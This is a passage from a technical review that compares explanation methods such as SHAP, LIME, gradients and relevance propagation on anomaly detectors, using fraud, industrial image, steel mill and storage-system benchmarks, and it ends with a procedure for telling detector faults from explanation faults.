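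The researchers chose detectors that performed well, so that any mismatch between the explanations and the annotations would more likely be due to the explainer. They excluded the most accurate fraud detector, a one-class SVM, because earlier work had found its decisions erratic. The table gives the average AUC in per cent for each explainer with its default settings. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the default reference is the training mean.

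| Explanation | Fraud cases | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22.7 | 50.2 |
| Random noise times input | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| LIME | 75.7 | 56.6 |
| SHAP | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| Gradient (absolute value) | 50.4 | 72.4 |
| Gradient times input | 88.1 | 76.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8 | 64.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 65.3 | 65.0 |

Gradient times input ranks first on both detectors. LIME and SHAP tie on the fraud cases, where SHAP's results varied between cases with a standard deviation of 17.1 points. On the images, LIME is only slightly better than noise.

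The 22.7 for random noise is odd, because a random ranking should average 50. The encoding of the records may be responsible. A field with many categories becomes many yes-or-no columns, and if the evaluation adds up the noise in those columns, such fields rank high regardless of the explanation method. Multiplying by the input would remove this effect, since it leaves only the column for the record's own category. That fits the rise from 22.7 to 52.3. Some of the gap between the plain gradient and gradient times input on the fraud cases may have the same cause, which would make it weak evidence about gradients.

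The results also depend on the measure. Tritscher and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between attributions and annotations, which reflects the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. SHAP scored lower than random noise on the wire mesh (−5.3 against 6.3, where 100 is a perfect match), although its AUC was 14 points higher.

### Changing the settings

The researchers then repeated the tests for SHAP and integrated gradients with other references. The last row of the table shows the results with the search that Takeishi and Kawahara proposed.

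| Reference | SHAP, fraud | SHAP, mesh | Integrated gradients, fraud | Integrated gradients, mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 74.4 | 64.5 | 78.8 | 64.1 |
| Zeros | 82.1 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 67.5 |
| Nearest normal input | 56.0 | 66.8 | 54.9 | 70.5 |
| Values that minimise the score | 88.6 | 57.7 | 90.8 | 96.2 |

On the fraud cases, SHAP's score ranges from 56.0 to 88.6 depending on the reference, with the detector and the rest of the explainer unchanged. This 32.6-point difference is larger than the 12.4-point difference between LIME and gradient times input at their defaults.

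Relevance propagation depended just as heavily on a different kind of setting. Tritscher and colleagues first treated the input as a constant when subtracting the autoencoder's reconstruction from it, which cuts the direct path from the input to the score. Restoring the path raised the AUC on the fraud cases from 65.3 to 88.0 and the cosine similarity from −22.0 to 62.2. But the attributions then lose a supposed advantage of the method, that they preserve the total score from layer to layer. The new result is almost the same as that of gradient times input, which is unsurprising because the two methods are equivalent under some propagation rules.

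They attribute holding the input constant to *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020). But the rule in that paper holds the reconstruction constant, which for an autoencoder gives exactly the squared residuals. The comparison does not include squared residuals, so the 65.3 shows how much harm a missing path can do but not how well the published rule works.

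With their best settings, SHAP, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and gradient times input all score between 88.0 and 90.8 on the fraud cases, so settings can matter as much as the choice between a model-agnostic and a model-internal method. The best SHAP result is not strictly model-agnostic if the search for SHAP's reference uses the detector's gradients. On the wire mesh, a gap remains between the two kinds of method, since SHAP never scores above 67.8.

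The score-minimising reference was SHAP's best on the fraud cases but its worst on the images, so these results don't support recommending it to everyone. An engineer with a new alarm has no annotations, and so can't tell which situation applies.

The 96.2 for integrated gradients should also be read with caution, because its reference images were the adversarial ones, in which the wire is still visibly bent. The method assigns zero to any pixel the search left unchanged, and in the example the researchers show, the search had altered pixels near the defects. Much of the localisation may therefore have come from the search rather than from integrated gradients.

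### The steel mill, the motor and the acoustic recordings

The cold-rolling study by Jakubowski and colleagues rated SHAP the most faithful method, but it contradicts the fraud results less directly than its ranking might suggest. It compared only model-agnostic methods, which excluded gradients and relevance propagation, and its faithfulness test did not use annotations.

The causes were available, since the researchers simulated the mill themselves. They produced 20,000 samples, 3 per cent of them anomalous, with four kinds of fault: more friction at the rolls, less efficient bearings, less efficient motors and an abnormal schedule for thinning the steel. They used this knowledge for only one informal check. A motor fault affects a single variable, so a correct explanation of it should be short. The measure of length was the entropy

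$$C=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}P_i\ln P_i ,$$

where $P_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the absolute attributions. It is zero if one feature gets everything and about 3.74 if all 42 variables share equally. Most explanations were near the upper end, but some of SHAP's explanations of the autoencoders were much shorter, and these belonged to motor faults. That is encouraging, though an explanation can be short and still name the wrong variable.

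Another problem is that they generated explanations for every anomaly in the validation data, including those the detector missed. The ordinary autoencoder caught 74 per cent of the anomalies and the isolation forest 34 per cent, so about two thirds of the isolation forest's explanations concern inputs it did not flag. A faithful explanation of a missed anomaly describes why the input received its score, and that reason may have nothing to do with the fault.

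Physical knowledge can replace annotations when there are few of them. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* includes an alarm caused by an unbalanced rotor, which one would expect to affect vibration. The method's counterfactual changed only two vibration signals, while the detector's reconstruction and a counterfactual without feature selection changed every signal. The method also removed the flag for 1,338 of 1,350 detected anomalies, but that figure doesn't measure whether it changed the right signals in the other cases.

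Annotations may also cover only the clearer cases. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, annotators marked clearly audible intervals of at least one second, and the researchers excluded recordings with unclear acoustic signatures. Researchers cannot use such annotations to measure how well an explanation locates fainter anomalies.

### A storage system with 171 metrics

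*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHAD, a benchmark of 215 recordings of a distributed storage system. Each recording lasts 18 hours and tracks 171 metrics, such as disk traffic and network delay, once a minute. In 83 recordings nothing goes wrong. In the others, the researchers disconnected disks, cut or degraded a server's network connection, or killed storage processes ("nodes"), so they know which component failed and when.

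They tested 18 detectors and examined the explanations of three that detected anomalies well. OmniAnomaly reconstructs the data with a recurrent network, a convolutional network (CNN) predicts the next values, and KMeansAD measures distances to clusters. For each detector, they ranked the metrics by their contribution to the anomaly score. They scored these rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain, which is 1 if the annotated metrics fill the top places and decreases as they rank lower.

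| Failure | Annotated metrics (average) | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Several disks at different times | 11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Servers at different times | 94 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
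| Gradual server degradation | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Nodes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Nodes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Nodes at different times | 115 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

No detector beats the random ranking by more than 0.03 on any kind of failure, and averaged over the nine rows, all three do slightly worse than random. A random ranking does nearly as well as the 0.60 for nodes on several servers, because about 59 per cent of the metrics in those recordings are annotated.

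Stanzione and colleagues conclude that good detection does not bring useful diagnosis with it. I think the table supports that, with two qualifications.

The annotations mark only the metrics of the component the researchers attacked. When a disk disappears, the system rebuilds the lost copies on other disks, and a detector that reacts to this extra work counts as wrong even if its ranking is faithful. This may be why all three detectors score 0.00 for a single disk. A disconnected disk transfers no data, so its readings may become flat and easy to predict while the unusual activity happens elsewhere.

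The test also covers only the contributions that the detectors themselves provide. Nobody has used it to show whether SHAP, LIME or gradients would do better or worse. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would easily solve the problem. Many attribution methods change features as if they were independent, but the sensors in a monitoring system depend on one another and on their own past.

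### Detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

When an explanation misses the annotated defect, the detector may be at fault. Researchers call a model that reaches the right answer from the wrong features a Clever Hans, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's gestures. To look for such detectors, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) trained a kernel density estimator (which scores an image by its distance to the training images), an autoencoder and a deep one-class network on altered handwritten digits and on the MVTec photographs of manufactured goods. Their Clever Hans score is the detection AUC minus the cosine similarity between the relevance map and the annotation, both in per cent. The table lists some of the highest scores, with the similarity calculated from the other two columns.

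| Detector | Images | Detection AUC | Clever Hans score | Similarity to annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder | Bottles | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrushes | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Zippers | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

On an open zipper, the deep network's relevance lay mostly along the border between the fabric and the white background. On a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's relevance lay on fine details around the edge.

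A high Clever Hans score does not prove that a detector is bad, however. If a defect covers 100 pixels and the detector relies entirely on one of them, a faithful map has a cosine similarity of only 10 per cent, even though all the relevance is inside the defect. An unfaithful explanation of a good detector would also produce a high score.

The autoencoder's map of the contaminated bottle shows squared residuals, so the edge of the bottle does account for most of the score. But if the edge were equally hard to reconstruct in every bottle, it could not explain how the detector separated contaminated bottles from clean ones with an AUC of 95. Whether a bottle is flagged depends on how far its score exceeds those of clean bottles, while the map divides up the whole score. Subtracting the average map of clean bottles would show whether the contamination disturbs the reconstruction of the edge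 or only adds a little error to the large amount present in every bottle.

Kauffmann and colleagues trace the wrong features to the structure of the detectors more than to the data. With the kernel density estimator, for example, distances between images become nearly equal when there are many pixels, and the score is then approximately

$$s(x)\approx\|x-\bar{x}\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average normal image. Every pixel that differs from the average adds to the score, whether or not it is part of a defect. The grain of a piece of wood can therefore outweigh a few small holes. Averaging the standardised scores of the three detectors reduced the problem, at some cost in detection compared with the deep network alone.

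### Testing a suspicion by changing the data

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using an explanation to predict how a detector will fail. It examines D2Neighbors, a simple detector that scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared distances to the normal training images. D2Neighbors did surprisingly well on five MVTec categories. Relevance maps showed that much of the score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from the background.

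To find out what the detector was reacting to there, they explained the score in terms of spatial frequencies, which range from broad shapes to pixel-sized detail. They inserted a step that converts the image into frequencies and back again, which leaves the score unchanged. If the frequency patterns $v_k$ are perpendicular and have length one, the squared distance to a training image $u$ is

$$\|x-u\|^2=\sum_k\bigl(v_k\cdot(x-u)\bigr)^2 ,$$

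so each frequency has its own term. The background relevance turned out to come mostly from high frequencies.

The same approach resolves the earlier difficulty with the two-sensor detector. If we describe the readings by their level, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and their disagreement, $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, instead of by sensor, the score is exactly the square of the disagreement. At (3, 1), the disagreement gets the whole score of 2 and the level gets zero, for every reference $(c,c)$. The explanation still does not show which sensor is broken, but it no longer gives each sensor a share of the score that could suggest it does.

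If D2Neighbors relies on high frequencies, removing them should lower its scores. Kauffmann and colleagues removed them by shrinking the photographs with a better method, which smooths the transitions between pixels. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. When they blurred the images before passing them to the detector, the F1 score was 0.94 on the original images and 0.93 on the new ones.

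This is good evidence that the explanation was faithful, and it required no annotation of the background. The drop in F1 somewhat overstates the damage, because all the images' scores fell and a new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. The F1 of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 under the same change, and the blur raised it to 0.96.

### Heatmaps that miss the defect

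*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* reports cases in which either the detector or the explanation method could be at fault. Its detector is a variational autoencoder trained together with a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It classified 90 per cent of hazelnut images and 80 per cent of screw images correctly, with thresholds chosen on the same test images. For four screws that it correctly flagged, the LIME and SHAP maps peaked away from the damage. For one of these, both methods gave low values to the damaged thread. The study suggests that the detector flagged such images for the wrong reasons.

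Some errors in the explanations may come from the explainers, though. LIME's map of a hazelnut with a small hole improved when the researchers drew its patches with knowledge of the defect, so the original patches were partly responsible for the poor map.

A more serious doubt concerns the function that LIME explained. The detector's score is the largest residual of any pixel. For LIME, the researchers instead replaced patches of the image with their reconstructions and measured the mean squared difference between the result and the original image. They did not send the composites back through the detector. The difference is zero in every patch that stays and equals the residual in every patch that changes, so

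$$f=\frac1n\sum_{\text{replaced patches}}\ \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{patch}} r_p^2 ,$$

where $r_p$ is the residual of pixel $p$ and $n$ is the number of pixels. This is exactly linear in the patches. Apart from its sign and any regularisation, LIME's slope for a patch is just the patch's total squared residual, and Shapley values for the same function would be the same totals. The 5,000 composites, which took about 20 seconds per image, recover sums that one could compute directly from the residual map.

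The patch with the largest total may not contain the pixel that set the anomaly score. If a patch has 100 pixels with a residual of 10 at each, its squared residuals total 10,000. A patch with a single residual of 90 has a total of only 8,100, but that residual sets the score. The map would highlight the first patch, even though the detector flagged the image because of the second. To find out whether the damaged thread caused the flag, one can look up the position of the largest residual.

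### Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Sometimes no faithful explanation could highlight the defect, because the defect adds nothing to the score. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders reconstruct some inputs perfectly even though they lie arbitrarily far from all normal data. Let the columns of $V$ be the perpendicular, unit-length directions that the autoencoder keeps, and take any combination of them, $a=cV^{\mathsf T}$. Its reconstruction is

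$$aVV^{\mathsf T}=cV^{\mathsf T}VV^{\mathsf T}=cV^{\mathsf T}=a ,$$

because $V^{\mathsf T}V$ is the identity. The residual is zero however large $c$ is. They extend the argument to a simple non-linear network trained on points along the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, the same normal data as in the two-sensor example, and report similar failures in experiments on tables and images.

In the two-sensor detector, a reading of (30, 30) scores zero even if normal readings never exceed 3.5. An anomaly like this raises no alarm by itself, but it can occur alongside another deviation that does. Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors and two pressure sensors, and the detector adds up the two-sensor score for each pair and flags the machine if the total exceeds 0.1. The machine overheats, both temperature sensors correctly read 30, and the pressure sensors happen to differ by 0.6. The detector flags the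 machine because the pressures contribute 0.18 to the total, while the temperatures contribute nothing.

An expert would annotate the temperatures, but residuals, gradients, and Shapley values with any normal reference all give the temperatures zero and assign the whole 0.18 to the pressures. These explanations are all faithful to the detector, even though they match the annotation very poorly.

### Finding out which one is at fault

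When a highlighted region and an annotated one disagree, the detector can usually settle the matter in a few queries:

1. Record the score of the flagged input and the typical scores of normal inputs.
2. Repair the annotated region, leave everything else alone, and score the result. The best replacement is what the region should have looked like, such as the same part of an intact object or the reading of a working sensor.
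3. Return to the original input and do the same with the highlighted region. If the regions overlap, alter only the parts they do not share, and keep the altered areas about equal in size.
4. Alter a random region of the same size as a control. Also make each replacement in a normal input, to check that the replacement doesn't raise the score by itself.

| Repairing the annotated region | Repairing the highlighted region | Likely fault |
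|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score | Changes little | The explanation missed what the detector relies on |
| Changes little | Lowers the score | The detector relies on something other than the defect |
| Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Perhaps neither: the detector may use both regions or compare them |
| Changes little | Changes little | Unclear: repair both regions together and try other replacements |

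For the overheated machine, setting both temperatures to 2 leaves the score at 0.18, while making the pressures equal brings it to zero, so the detector is at fault. Repairing the whole annotated region at once is important because resetting only one temperature sensor would make the two readings differ by 28 and raise the score to about 392.

Suppose the two-sensor detector receives the readings (3, 1), sensor 1 is broken, and an explanation highlights sensor 2. Changing either reading to match the other brings the score to zero, so neither the detector nor the explanation is at fault for the mismatch.

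The case in the bottom row of the table is common with scores like the largest residual. If two regions have almost equally large residuals, the score stays high after one is repaired because the other remains. Copying each region into a normal input and seeing which copy raises the score can then distinguish them, as long as the borders of the copied region do not create a new anomaly.
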